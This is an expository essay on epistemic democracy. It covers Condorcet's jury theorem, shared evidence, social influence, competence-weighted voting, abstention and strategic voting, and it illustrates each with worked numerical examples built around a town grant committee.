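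Amartya Sen answered that a planner may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare, and may even need them. People make rough comparisons all the time without a common unit. Most would agree, for example, that eviction harms a family more than losing $100 harms a comfortable household. A rough comparison is sometimes enough to judge a proposal. In the opening example, the losers' total is 2.9 times the winners', so the proposal would still do more harm than good if we had overestimated the losers' stakes by a factor of two.

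Pivato accepts that comparisons between people are meaningful but treats them as highly uncertain in practice. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, he gives each voter an unknown conversion factor between their own scale and a common one, and assumes that voters also make random errors in reporting their utilities. In a large population, these errors mostly cancel out. In one example with 600,000 voters, the option with the highest reported total has a 99 percent chance of coming within 0.2 units of the best possible average benefit, on a scale 18 units long. But errors that all point the same way don't cancel. If poor residents consistently reported smaller numbers than rich residents for equally important needs, a larger electorate would not remove the bias.

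Methods that infer people's stakes from their behavior have a similar weakness. Pivato points out that models in which the chance of voting depends on utility implicitly compare people's utilities. Krishna and Morgan's model in effect measures stakes against the trouble of voting, and quadratic voting measures them in money. If one person finds it harder than another to spare an hour at the polls or a dollar, these methods will give that person's stakes too little weight.

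## Shared errors and unequal expertise

Under Condorcet's theorem, large groups are reliable because their members' mistakes cancel out, and the version for informed preferences relies on the same effect. Suppose all five committee members read the advice centre's annual report, which exaggerates what the centre saved. Their mistakes will tend to favour the same project, and a sixth member who had read the report would probably make the same mistakes.

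### Why secret ballots don't make votes independent

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters' judgments are independent. A secret ballot prevents members from copying one another's votes, but it does not ensure this independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that influences several voters can violate the assumption, even if they never meet. Examples include evidence they have all seen, a method they all learned and the heat of the room in which they vote.

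In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asked a group of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession was coming, and kept them from talking to one another. If the banks' balance sheets looked much healthier than they were, most reasonable economists would have given the wrong answer. Asking more economists would not have helped, because they would have relied on the same figures.

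Suppose the committee's shared evidence points to the better project in four comparisons out of five and to the worse one in the fifth. Each member has a 0.7 chance of being right when the evidence is good and a 0.3 chance when it is misleading. Each member's overall competence is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If Ana is right, the evidence was probably good, so the chance that Ben is right rises from 0.62 to 0.66. If Ana is wrong, it falls to 0.55. The table compares this group's reliability with that of an equally competent group whose members err independently.

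| Number of voters | Independent voters | Voters with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.702 |
| 11 | 0.796 | 0.753 |
| 101 | 0.993 | 0.800 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.8 |

Sharing evidence makes little difference to a committee of five, which would be right about 70 percent of the time instead of 72. It matters far more to a large electorate. A majority of 101 voters is almost certain to be right when the evidence is good and wrong when it is misleading. As the electorate grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches but does not exceed 80 percent, the proportion of comparisons in which the evidence is good.

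### The tension between independence and competence

Considering only votes that rest on the same evidence can restore independence. If an observer already knows that the annual report is misleading, Ana's mistake gives no further information about whether Ben is wrong too. But each member's competence is then only 0.3, and the theorem predicts that a large majority will be wrong.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this problem is general. It is reasonable to believe that judges are right more often than wrong over a wide range of cases, and also that their votes are independent once everything that influences more than one of them is held fixed. But the theorem needs both assumptions to hold for the same set of cases, and a set narrow enough to give independence may contain only cases where the evidence is misleading.

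An observer usually can't tell whether shared evidence has misled the voters in a given case. Suppose almost everyone who reads the annual report votes for the advice centre. Competence on this question must then be close to 1 or close to 0, but the observer can't tell which without knowing which project did more good. Dietrich gives the example of an innocent defendant who confesses in court to protect the real murderer. The judges would probably all convict, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake.

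Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a theorem that makes weaker assumptions. They let competence vary from problem to problem, so that it is high on easy problems and below one half on misleading ones. Votes need to be independent only once the problem, including all shared influences, is fixed. All voters must be equally competent on any given problem, and their competence must "tend to exceed" one half, meaning that for any amount ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as common as a competence of ½ − ε. For the committee, a competence of 0.7 occurs four times as often as a competence of 0.3, so the condition holds.

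Under these assumptions, larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but the probability of a correct majority approaches

Pr(competence > ½) + ½ × Pr(competence = ½).

This limit is below 1 unless competence always exceeds one half.

The condition on competence requires more than an average above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who have a competence of 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the rest, so a single voter is right 74 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 101 of them would be right only about 71 percent of the time, and among 10,001 about 51 percent, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong on problems where each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The example fails the condition because a competence of 0.49 is common while 0.51 never occurs.

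The theorem also implies that a community can improve its decisions more by improving its shared evidence than by adding voters. If the town paid for an audit that made the shared evidence misleading in only one comparison out of ten, five members would be right about 77 percent of the time. Without the audit, even 11 members would be right only 75 percent of the time. Under Condorcet's original assumptions, a large electorate has almost no need for education and discussion, because slightly competent voters are already almost certain to reach the right decision together. Under the new assumptions, how often voters are misled limits how accurate even a large electorate can be, and education and discussion can change that limit.

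### Shared errors within small groups

Correlated errors do less harm if they are confined to small groups. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that large electorates still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters (a measure of how much their errors move together) becomes small as the electorate grows.

Suppose 10,000 residents all read one newsletter, which misleads them in one comparison out of five. About 70 percent of them vote correctly when it doesn't mislead them and about 30 percent when it does, so the majority is right about 80 percent of the time. Now suppose they live in 1,000 neighbourhoods of ten people, each with its own equally unreliable newsletter. In any comparison, about 200 newsletters will mislead their readers and about 800 will not. The expected share of correct votes is 62 percent in both cases, but with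 1,000 newsletters the actual share is almost always within two points of 62, so the majority is almost always right.

Pivato also reports Guillermo Owen's argument that an indirect vote can be more reliable than a direct one when votes within each group are correlated. For example, if one neighbourhood were much larger than the rest, a misleading newsletter there could sway enough people to decide a direct vote. Giving each neighbourhood one vote would limit the newsletter's effect to a single vote, but it would also give residents of small neighbourhoods more influence per person.

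Ideally, every voter collects separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. The town could do the same by asking each member to interview different households, instead of giving everyone the same report. Even then, a flaw in the test or the interview questions would affect all the results.

### What happens when voters see each other's choices

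Many online votes display running totals, which give voters another shared influence. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), examined this effect with 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the band and song names. The researchers randomly divided the others between eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

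In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the group that saw no counts. Which songs succeeded also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but "any other result was possible".

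Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. Their experiment therefore shows that social influence can move a result away from what independent voters would choose, but not that it makes a crowd less accurate about a fact. The finding suggests that if a community publishes running totals, a few early votes could decide which of several decent projects wins. The final margin might look like strong agreement even though a rerun could produce a different winner.

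Lorenz and co-authors (2011) asked 144 students to estimate factual quantities with known answers and to revise their estimates over five rounds. Some students saw the others' estimates or their average, while a control group saw neither. Seeing this information made estimates more alike and students more confident, but did not reduce their collective error. Becker and co-authors (2017), however, found that exchanging estimates made groups more accurate when everyone had a similar number of contacts, but could make them less accurate when one person was connected to everyone else.

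The committee's five estimates of what the advice centre saved show how both results can occur. The estimates were 60, 80, 90, 110 and 130, in thousands of dollars, with a mean of 94 and a true value of 90. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, members become more alike and their average squared error falls from 600 to 162, but the mean stays at 94. If only Elsa, whose estimate of 130 was the furthest from the truth, moves halfway, the mean improves to 90.4. Exchange helps the group when people with worse estimates revise them more, which is how Becker and co-authors explained their result.

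Studies therefore seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions and saw one another's answers between rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third. Individual accuracy can improve in this way even if the group's average doesn't move. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that when the average is biased, convergence makes estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value, which can look like well-founded agreement.

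In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer a further explanation, based on a reanalysis of four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of a centralised network depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Suppose all five committee members move halfway towards one influential colleague. With the estimates above, the group's mean becomes more accurate if that colleague is Ben or Carla, and less accurate if it is Ana, Dev or Elsa. But if the estimates had been 50, 70, 90, 110 and 480, the mean would have been 160, and moving towards anyone except Elsa would have improved it.

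Estimates of the second kind are common. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports that first answers to 84 percent of 32 factual questions were consistent with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. If a crowd takes the mean of such estimates, a centralised network can help by reducing the effect of extreme answers. Taking the median would also do this, without giving one member so much influence.

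### Unequal competence and the size of a group

Condorcet's theorem and the theorem for shared evidence both assume that all voters are equally competent. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, drop this assumption but keep independence. They prove that as the number of voters grows, the accuracy of the majority approaches 1 if average competence is above one half, and 0 if it is below. The distribution around the average doesn't matter in the limit, so a town with many poorly informed voters can still decide well.

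In a small group, an average competence above one half doesn't guarantee that the majority is right more than half the time. If three members have competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28, their average is 0.52, but the majority is right only when at least one of the two weaker members is right, which happens 48 percent of the time. Conversely, with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0, the average is 0.48 but the majority is right 52 percent of the time.

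When average competence is exactly one half, its distribution affects the group's accuracy however large the group is. The most favourable arrangement gives a bare majority of members equal competence and everyone else zero. In a group of n voters, (n + 1)/2 of them then have a competence of n/(n + 1), and the group is right only if all of them are. The probability of this is (n/(n + 1))^((n + 1)/2), which is 0.58 for five voters and approaches 0.61 as the group grows. The least favourable arrangement is the mirror image, and the group's probability of being right then approaches 0.39.

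A majority that does better than chance can still do worse than its best member. Suppose Ana has a competence of 0.9, while Ben and Carla each have 0.6. If all three vote, Ben and Carla correct Ana only when she is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. They overrule her when she is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.144. The majority is therefore right 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for Ana alone.

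A large enough crowd can make up for this. By Condorcet's theorem, 41 independent voters with a competence of 0.6 would be right slightly more often than Ana alone. Three specialists with a competence of 0.8 would be right 89.6 percent of the time, about as often as 39 such voters. But if the crowd relied on shared evidence that misled it in one comparison out of five, its accuracy could never exceed 80 percent. Three specialists with independent sources would be right more often than such a crowd of any size. If the specialists relied on the same evidence as everyone else, they would lose much of this advantage.

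Enlarging a group may also reduce its members' competence, for example if a fixed budget for informing them has to reach more people. Suppose the margin by which each voter's competence exceeds one half is inversely proportional to the size of the group. By majority vote, five voters with a competence of 0.7 would be right 84 percent of the time, 25 voters with 0.54 about 66 percent, and 125 voters with 0.508 about 57 percent. Pivato shows that large groups can still approach the truth when competence declines with size, but only if the decline is slow enough. These comparisons are theoretical, but Miller tested groups on classroom exams with correct answers, and the best student scored higher on average than the class's most common answer.

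### Weighting votes by competence

The committee could also count everyone's vote but give Ana's more weight. The best weights come from comparing the probability of the observed votes under each answer. This calculation assumes that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, that votes are independent, and that each member's competence, pᵢ, is the same whichever project is better. If the advice centre is better, the probability of the observed votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who chose the centre and 1 − pⱼ for everyone who chose the workshop. If the workshop is better, it is the product of 1 − pᵢ for the centre's supporters and pⱼ for the workshop's.

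Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds in favour of the centre:

product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the centre's supporters ÷ product of pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) over the workshop's supporters.

The centre is more likely to be better if these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the committee should give each member a weight of

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and choose the project with the larger total. No other rule based on these votes can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer every time. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984.

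Ana's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and the other two each have a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Ben and Carla together can't outweigh her, so the best rule for these three is to follow Ana. It would take six people like Ben to overrule her. A group of Ana and six such members would be right 90.1 percent of the time with the best weights, but only 79.3 percent under simple majority rule. A member with a competence of one half gets no weight, and one with a competence of 0.4 gets a weight of −0.41, because their vote for a project is evidence against it.

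The weights can do harm if members share evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a competence of 0.9 but always vote alike because both rely on the same auditor, while Carla, Dev and Elsa judge independently with a competence of 0.75 each. The formula gives Ana and Ben a total weight of 4.39 and the other three 3.30, so Ana and Ben outvote the other three. But their two votes reflect only the auditor's judgment, which should count once, with a weight of 2.20. If the other three all disagree with the auditor, the odds are three to one that the auditor is wrong.

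### Learning who is competent without an answer key

A community can only use these weights if it knows its voters' competence. With an answer key, it could count how often each person had been right. Without one, it might look at how often people agree. If two members vote independently and agree in a proportion a of their decisions, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three members give three such equations and three unknowns. With competences of 0.9 for Ana and 0.6 each for Ben and Carla, Ana agrees with each of the others 58 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla agree 52 percent of the time. Solving the equations recovers the competences, provided the members are known to be better than chance.

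In practice, the method needs a lot of data and can badly misjudge competence. Distinguishing an agreement rate of 52 percent from one of 50 would take about 2,500 votes, far more than a grant committee holds. Shared sources can also distort the estimates. If Ben and Carla agree 90 percent of the time because they read the same newspaper, and each agrees with Ana 58 percent of the time, the equations give Ana a competence of 0.59 and the other two 0.95. Another approach is to ask voters to predict one another's answers, as in the "surprisingly popular" method.

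*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes short knowledge tests instead. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue and review one another's for clarity, accuracy and bias. Each person then answers a random selection of questions they neither wrote nor reviewed. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer to a question with q options loses 1/(q − 1) points, so guessing earns nothing on average. The score sets the weight of the person's vote on that issue only, within fixed limits.

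The paper proves that if competence varies, any such weights that rise with competence increase the average strength of the evidence for the right answer. This doesn't guarantee better decisions, because the weights may also make the total more variable. Calculations for 501 voters and ten questions still predict higher accuracy, with the largest gains where average competence is close to one half and voters differ widely. These figures come from a normal approximation, not a trial with people, and assume that voters err independently and don't try to manipulate the test.

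The formula for turning test scores into voting weights also matters a great deal. Suppose each question has four options, and Ana gets nine out of ten right while Ben and Carla get six each. Ana's normalised score is 0.87 and theirs is 0.47. If weights equal scores, Ben and Carla can still outvote Ana by 0.93 to 0.87. The paper's version of the log-odds formula gives Ana a weight of 1.81 but makes Ben's and Carla's slightly negative, so their votes count against the project they choose. This seems wrong, because if Ben guesses whenever he doesn't know the answer, his score suggests that he knows about 47 percent of the answers and would get about 73 percent of two-option questions right. Even with a good test, scores would need to be converted carefully into estimates of competence.

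### Letting voters judge their own competence

Voters could also decide for themselves whether they know enough to take part. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models people who practise on a series of questions and find out after each whether they were right. They learn how good they are at the task without getting better at it. They then take part in the final vote only if they are confident enough that their competence exceeds one half. Someone who began with no idea of their competence and got three answers right and two wrong would be about two-thirds confident that it exceeds one half. They would vote if the required confidence were 50 percent and abstain if it were 75 percent.

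In Karge's simulations, half the group had a competence of 0.75 and the other half 0.35, and members answered 19 practice questions. If the required confidence is 50 percent and people start without a leaning either way, they vote if they got at least ten right. About 99 percent of the stronger half and about 9 percent of the weaker half would pass this test, which raises average competence among those voting from 0.55 to 0.72. Groups that used the rule were right more often than groups in which everyone voted. This held even when competent members began with too little confidence and incompetent ones with too much, because practice corrected these beliefs. But a very strict threshold made decisions worse, since many competent people also abstained.

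Karge suggests that language models voting together could use the same rule to reduce confident false answers, but leaves the experiments to future work. For a grant committee, the main obstacle is finding suitable practice questions. The town could audit some past projects and ask members to compare them before seeing the results. This would show who was good at judging projects like those, but not whether the evidence about the next pair was misleading. Karge's model also assumes that members judge independently, so the filter would not protect the group if all the confident members had read the same exaggerated report.

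### The objection to unequal votes

A rule that makes decisions more accurate may still be unfair to the people whose votes it discounts. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting* acknowledges that differences in knowledge do not by themselves justify differences in influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view that everyone has a right to an equal opportunity for influence, so excluding people from a democratic decision is unfair even if they are undoubtedly incompetent. Someone who holds this view would reject competence weights no matter how well the town measured competence.

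Estlund's objection is more open to evidence, because it rests on how hard it is to identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt. A test of ten multiple-choice questions would clearly not meet this standard. If Ben has a competence of 0.6 and Dev has 0.5, Dev will do at least as well as Ben on ten two-option questions about 41 percent of the time. Reducing someone's weight is milder than excluding them, so it might require less proof. But a negative weight counts a person's vote against the project they chose, which seems harder to justify than giving them no vote.

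Tests can also favour one side of a conflict of interest. A homeowner who has read about insulation may score better than a client of the advice centre, and a higher weight would give the homeowner more influence over whose household benefits as well as over questions of fact. Under Goodin and Spiekermann's condition, a better-informed minority can already defeat a less informed majority when votes count equally, and weighting votes by knowledge would make this easier. The problem is smaller if people vote only on a factual question, such as which project saved more money, and the community decides separately what to do with the answer.

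Voluntary abstention avoids Estlund's objection, because nobody else declares the abstainers incompetent. It can still change whose interests prevail, as abstention did on government services in Miller's simulation of the 1984 election. If clients of the advice centre were more likely than homeowners to doubt their own judgment, a rule that encouraged unsure voters to abstain could make the committee better informed but less representative.

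## Strategic voters: when tactics hide information and when they reveal it

A voter's evidence helps a group only if it affects how they vote. Ben wanted the correct answer, but he voted against his own signal because of what a tie among the other four members would imply. If other voters reason as he did, the majority of ballots may not match the majority of signals.

### The pivotal-voter argument

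Condorcet's theorem assumes informative voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this assumption can conflict with voters' own goals, even when they all want the same thing. In their model, sincere voting, in which people choose as they would if they were deciding alone, is not a Nash equilibrium, which means at least one voter could do better by changing only their own strategy.

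Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must judge whether the advice centre or the workshop did more good. Based on evidence all three have seen, the centre has a 0.7 chance of being better. Each member also has an independent signal that is right 60 percent of the time, whichever project is better. Carla's signal favours the workshop, and she assumes that Ana and Ben will each vote for the project their own signal favours. Her vote then decides the result only if their signals conflict, in which case those signals cancel out and leave her with the shared evidence and her own signal. The probability that the centre is better and her signal is wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that the workshop is better and her signal is right is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The centre is therefore better with probability 0.28/0.46, or about 61 percent, so Carla should vote for it.

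Ana and Ben can reason the same way, so informative voting is not an equilibrium. Adding members doesn't help, because the others' signals always cancel out when their votes tie. With signals of this kind, informative voting is an equilibrium under majority rule only if each member's competence is at least as high as the initial probability of the more likely option. Here competence is 0.6 and that probability is 0.7.

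If all three vote for the centre whatever their signals, they will be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent under informative voting. But the town will learn nothing new from the result. A different voting rule would make use of their signals. If the workshop could win only with all three votes, Carla would be pivotal only if Ana and Ben had both voted for it. Three signals in favour of the workshop would outweigh the shared evidence, so she could safely follow her signal. The panel would then be right 72 percent of the time.

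Carla would have voted for the centre even if she were deciding alone, because the shared evidence was stronger than her signal. Ben, deciding alone, would have followed his signal, which made the centre about 69 percent likely to be better. He changed his vote because the centre's publicity produced so many favourable signals that an even split among the others suggested the workshop was better.

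### Why tactics can help a group with a shared aim

Ben's tactical vote makes the committee more accurate. If all five members vote informatively in his example, the committee is right about 84 percent of the time. If only Ben switches to always voting for the workshop, accuracy rises to about 88 percent, because his fixed vote offsets the effect of the centre's publicity. If Carla also does this, the two overcorrect and accuracy falls to 83 percent. If all five do it, the workshop always wins and the committee is right only half the time.

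McLennan proved in 1998 that when voters share an aim, an equilibrium can do at least as well as honest voting. Bhattacharya (2007), in a draft of *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, summarises the result as saying that if sincere voting would aggregate the voters' information, some Nash equilibrium would do so too. The strategies that give the group the best chance of being right must be an equilibrium. Since everyone has the same goal, any change of strategy that made one member better off would also make the group more likely to be right, which is impossible if its chance is already the best it can be.

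In Ben's example, the best combination of strategies has one member always vote for the workshop and the other four vote informatively. None of the four has a reason to copy the first member, because a tie now requires signals more favourable to the centre and is therefore weaker evidence against it. The theorem doesn't explain how the committee would agree on who casts the fixed vote. It also doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as everyone voting for the workshop, where nobody gains by switching because no single vote can change the outcome.

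### Large elections in which people want different things

Feddersen and Pesendorfer extended the optimistic result in 1997 to large electorates in which voters disagree about how good a project must be to win their support. Ana might fund the advice centre only if it saved households more than $60,000, and Elsa only if it saved more than $90,000. As Bhattacharya explains, their model requires that when the facts change in one direction, every voter becomes more favourable to the same option. Under this condition, the outcome of a large election is almost surely the one that fully informed voters would choose, a property economists call full-information equivalence.

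The result is surprising because only a small fraction of voters use their signals, while most have views that no plausible signal would change. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 residents split evenly between two projects, and the other 500 vote by signals that are right 60 percent of the time. The expected margin is only one percentage point, but the project that the 500 would choose if informed still wins more than 99.9 percent of the time.

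The fixed votes usually won't balance, but strategic voting helps. Suppose the race would be much closer if the centre had done badly than if it had done well. A tie would then be strong evidence that it had done badly, and voters who were open to persuasion would turn against it. In equilibrium, the race must therefore be about equally close in both cases. But the centre gets more votes when it has done well, because more people receive favourable signals. Since the two vote shares differ but are about equally close to half, one must be above half and the other below. The centre therefore wins when it has done well and loses when it has done badly.

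In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han and colleagues consider voters who can also coordinate. Some voters in their model always prefer one option, some always prefer the other, and the rest prefer whichever suits the facts. They use strong equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it requires that no group can change its strategies to benefit at least one member without harming another. In a large vote, a set of strategies is an approximate strong equilibrium if and only if it almost surely produces the majority wish. This rules out the bad equilibrium in which everyone votes for the workshop, because the voters could agree on something better.

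Suppose even heavier publicity gives 90 percent of residents a favourable signal about the centre if it is the better project, and 60 percent if the workshop is better. Under informative voting, the centre wins either way. But if residents with a favourable signal vote for the centre only 70 percent of the time, and everyone else votes for the workshop, the centre gets about 63 percent of the vote when it is better and 42 percent when it is not. With this tactical voting, a large electorate would choose the better project in both cases, and the result would reveal information that informative voting hides.

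Strong equilibrium assumes a lot of cooperation within groups. In an example from Han and colleagues, one voter always wants to accept a proposal, another always wants to reject it, and a third wants the correct answer. If the first two vote as they wish, the third decides alone. If all three vote informatively instead, the third voter is more likely to get the correct answer, and the other two are no worse off because each outcome is as likely as before. This counts as a successful deviation. But each of the first two voters would gain by breaking the agreement, so it is unclear why the third would trust them.

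Even voters with a shared aim cannot always combine their evidence through a ballot. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2022), in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, identify a linearity condition that determines when large elections can do this. For example, suppose 10, 50 or 90 percent of residents see a queue outside the workshop, depending on its length. A short queue means few people want repairs, and a long one means the workshop is slow, so it deserves the grant only in the middle case. Whatever strategies residents follow, the workshop's expected vote in the middle case is the average of its expected votes in the other two, so if it loses in both of those, it must also lose in the middle case.

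### When less informed voters should abstain

Voters can also keep their opinions out of the result by not voting. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed constitutional amendment. The difficulty of getting to the polls can't explain the difference, and neither can fatigue, since such proposals come first on the ballot there. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) argue that poorly informed people may abstain to leave the decision to those who know more.

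In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, and the uninformed voters think there is a 90 percent chance that it is high. If the uninformed all voted for the status quo, any one of them could change the result only if informed voters had chosen the alternative, which they do only when it is cheap. Each uninformed voter would therefore do better to vote for the alternative, despite being 90 percent confident that it is worse. But if all of them did so, each would have a reason to vote for the status quo instead.

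Uninformed voters can solve this problem by abstaining. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter can change the result only by voting against a lone informed voter. This is known as the swing voter's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Some uninformed people should still vote if others will support a particular project regardless of the facts. Suppose 40 residents always support the advice centre and 30 always support the workshop. Ten more know which project is better and vote for it, and 20 want the better project but don't know which it is. If all 20 abstain, the centre wins by 50 votes to 30 when it is better, but the vote is tied at 40 each when the workshop is better. If ten of the 20 vote for the workshop and ten abstain, the better project wins by 50 to 40 in either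 case. The ten votes for the workshop cancel the centre's advantage among committed supporters, so the ten informed residents decide the result.

Few real electorates consist only of people who know the answer and people who know nothing, so *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) lets competence vary continuously from 0.5 to 1. People with weak signals still abstain, because their ballots count equally and could cancel better-informed ones. But turnout doesn't collapse as the electorate grows, even though each voter then has more peers with better information. If competence is evenly spread over this range, everyone above about 0.71 votes in a large electorate, which gives a turnout of about 59 percent. Some people below the average competence of 0.75 therefore still vote.

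McMurray proves that equilibrium turnout is optimal for the group. Forcing everyone to vote would add poor judgments and hide the information in people's willingness to take part. Excluding all but the experts would discard many moderately good judgments. When one person learns more, that person becomes more willing to vote and everyone else becomes more willing to abstain. The case for abstention depends on shared aims, because when aims differ, abstention can change whose interests prevail.

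### Why unanimity can increase mistakes

A committee that fears funding a bad project might require unanimous approval. Juries often require unanimity to protect innocent defendants. The rule would protect them well if each juror voted according to their own signal. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, three jurors would all vote to convict an innocent defendant only 2.7 percent of the time, and six jurors less than 0.1 percent.

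Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that strategic voting undermines this protection. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty. If those jurors are following their own signals, a juror with an innocent signal should infer that the rest of the evidence points to guilt and vote guilty too. If every juror did this, guilty votes would carry no information, so in equilibrium jurors with innocent signals vote guilty only some of the time.

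Let p be a juror's competence and s the probability of voting guilty after an innocent signal. Jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty. Each juror then votes guilty with probability g = p + (1 − p)s if the defendant is guilty and h = (1 − p) + ps if the defendant is innocent. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error are equally bad. With n jurors, someone with an innocent signal is willing to vote either way only if

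(1 − p)gⁿ⁻¹ = phⁿ⁻¹.

The table gives the solution for p = 0.7.

| Jurors | Vote guilty after an innocent signal | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |
| Limit | 100% | 23% | 47% |

Under unanimity, a larger jury convicts more innocent people, because each juror assumes that more colleagues have seen evidence of guilt. Under simple majority rule, three jurors would convict 22 percent of innocent defendants and acquit 22 percent of guilty ones. With 11 jurors, both rates would fall to 8 percent, and they would approach zero as the jury grew. With three jurors, unanimity still protects the innocent better than majority rule does, but it acquits half of the guilty. The last row of the table illustrates what *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the Jury Paradox, in which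 the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity never approaches zero.

The result depends on treating any disagreement as an acquittal and on jurors not talking. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for a mistrial or for discussion before the vote, and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other rule. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote can decide the outcome when everyone else votes to acquit, so jurors no longer assume that everyone else favours conviction. If jurors can talk first, those with similar standards of proof have little reason to lie to one another, and they will usually agree on the verdict once they have pooled their signals. A grant committee that meets before voting is in a similar position if its members want the same thing.

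### When new information divides people

The optimistic results for large elections require information to push voters in the same direction. Bhattacharya gives an example in which it does not. An isolated country votes on joining the World Trade Organization, and nobody knows whether free trade would help its industry or its agriculture. Industrial workers want to join only if it would help industry, and farmers only if it would help agriculture. Bhattacharya calls this preference reversal. In the 2007 model, preference reversal creates equilibria in which the wrong option is very likely to win in one of the two cases, however accurate the signals are and whatever the size of the groups.

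The same thing can happen in a vote on a housing tax. Suppose the tax might raise or lower rents, and landlords make up 60 percent of voters. Landlords support the tax only if it raises rents, and tenants only if it lowers them. If everyone thinks a tie would indicate that the tax raises rents, most landlords will vote for it and most tenants against. The tax will then pass even if it lowers rents, even though landlords would have rejected it had they known.

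This mistaken outcome can sustain itself. Suppose that more tenants than landlords would still let their signals change their votes. If the tax does raise rents, more people will receive signals that it does, and wavering tenants will turn against it. The tax's lead will shrink, so a tie is more likely when the tax raises rents, just as voters assumed. Under the conditions of the 1997 model, such beliefs correct themselves because everyone who responds to the evidence shifts their vote in the same direction.

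The published version of the paper, Bhattacharya (2013), states a precise condition for avoiding such failures. For any change in beliefs, a randomly chosen voter must be more likely to switch towards one particular option than away from it. The case where tenants waver more than landlords violates this condition. Kim and Fey (2005) also study voters with opposite interests, and find equilibria in which up to two-thirds of the electorate are dissatisfied with the result.

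Votes that reward projects for past merit may be fairly safe from this problem, since evidence that a project saved more money makes it more attractive to anyone who cares about the town's savings. Votes on future spending are more exposed. Suppose residents don't know whether an insulation scheme will cover owner-occupied houses or rented flats. If they learn that it will cover houses, owners will like it more and renters less. Bhattacharya argues that such reversals are typical when voters care about several issues at once, as residents usually do.

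### Coalitions with opposed interests

Groups with opposed interests may also coordinate. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) finds that if the larger group's size exceeds a threshold, every approximate strong equilibrium produces the outcome the majority wants. Below the threshold, no strong equilibrium exists.

The threshold is easy to derive when signals are right with probability p, whichever way the facts turn out. Let M again be the larger group's share of voters. If its members vote informatively, the correct choice for them gets pM of the vote on average. The smaller group can vote as a block for one option regardless of its signals. When that option is the wrong one for the majority, the correct one must win without any help from the minority, which requires

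pM > ½, or M > 1/(2p).

The larger group needs more than about 83 percent of the vote when p is 0.6, and more than about 56 percent when p is 0.9. Below that threshold, no strategy is stable. If the minority always votes for the tax, the majority will vote for it less often to compensate, and the minority then does better by always voting against it. Majority rule would have worked for any M above one half if the facts had been known or if everyone had shared the same interests. Below the threshold it fails because the majority is uncertain and the minority has a reason to exploit that uncertainty.

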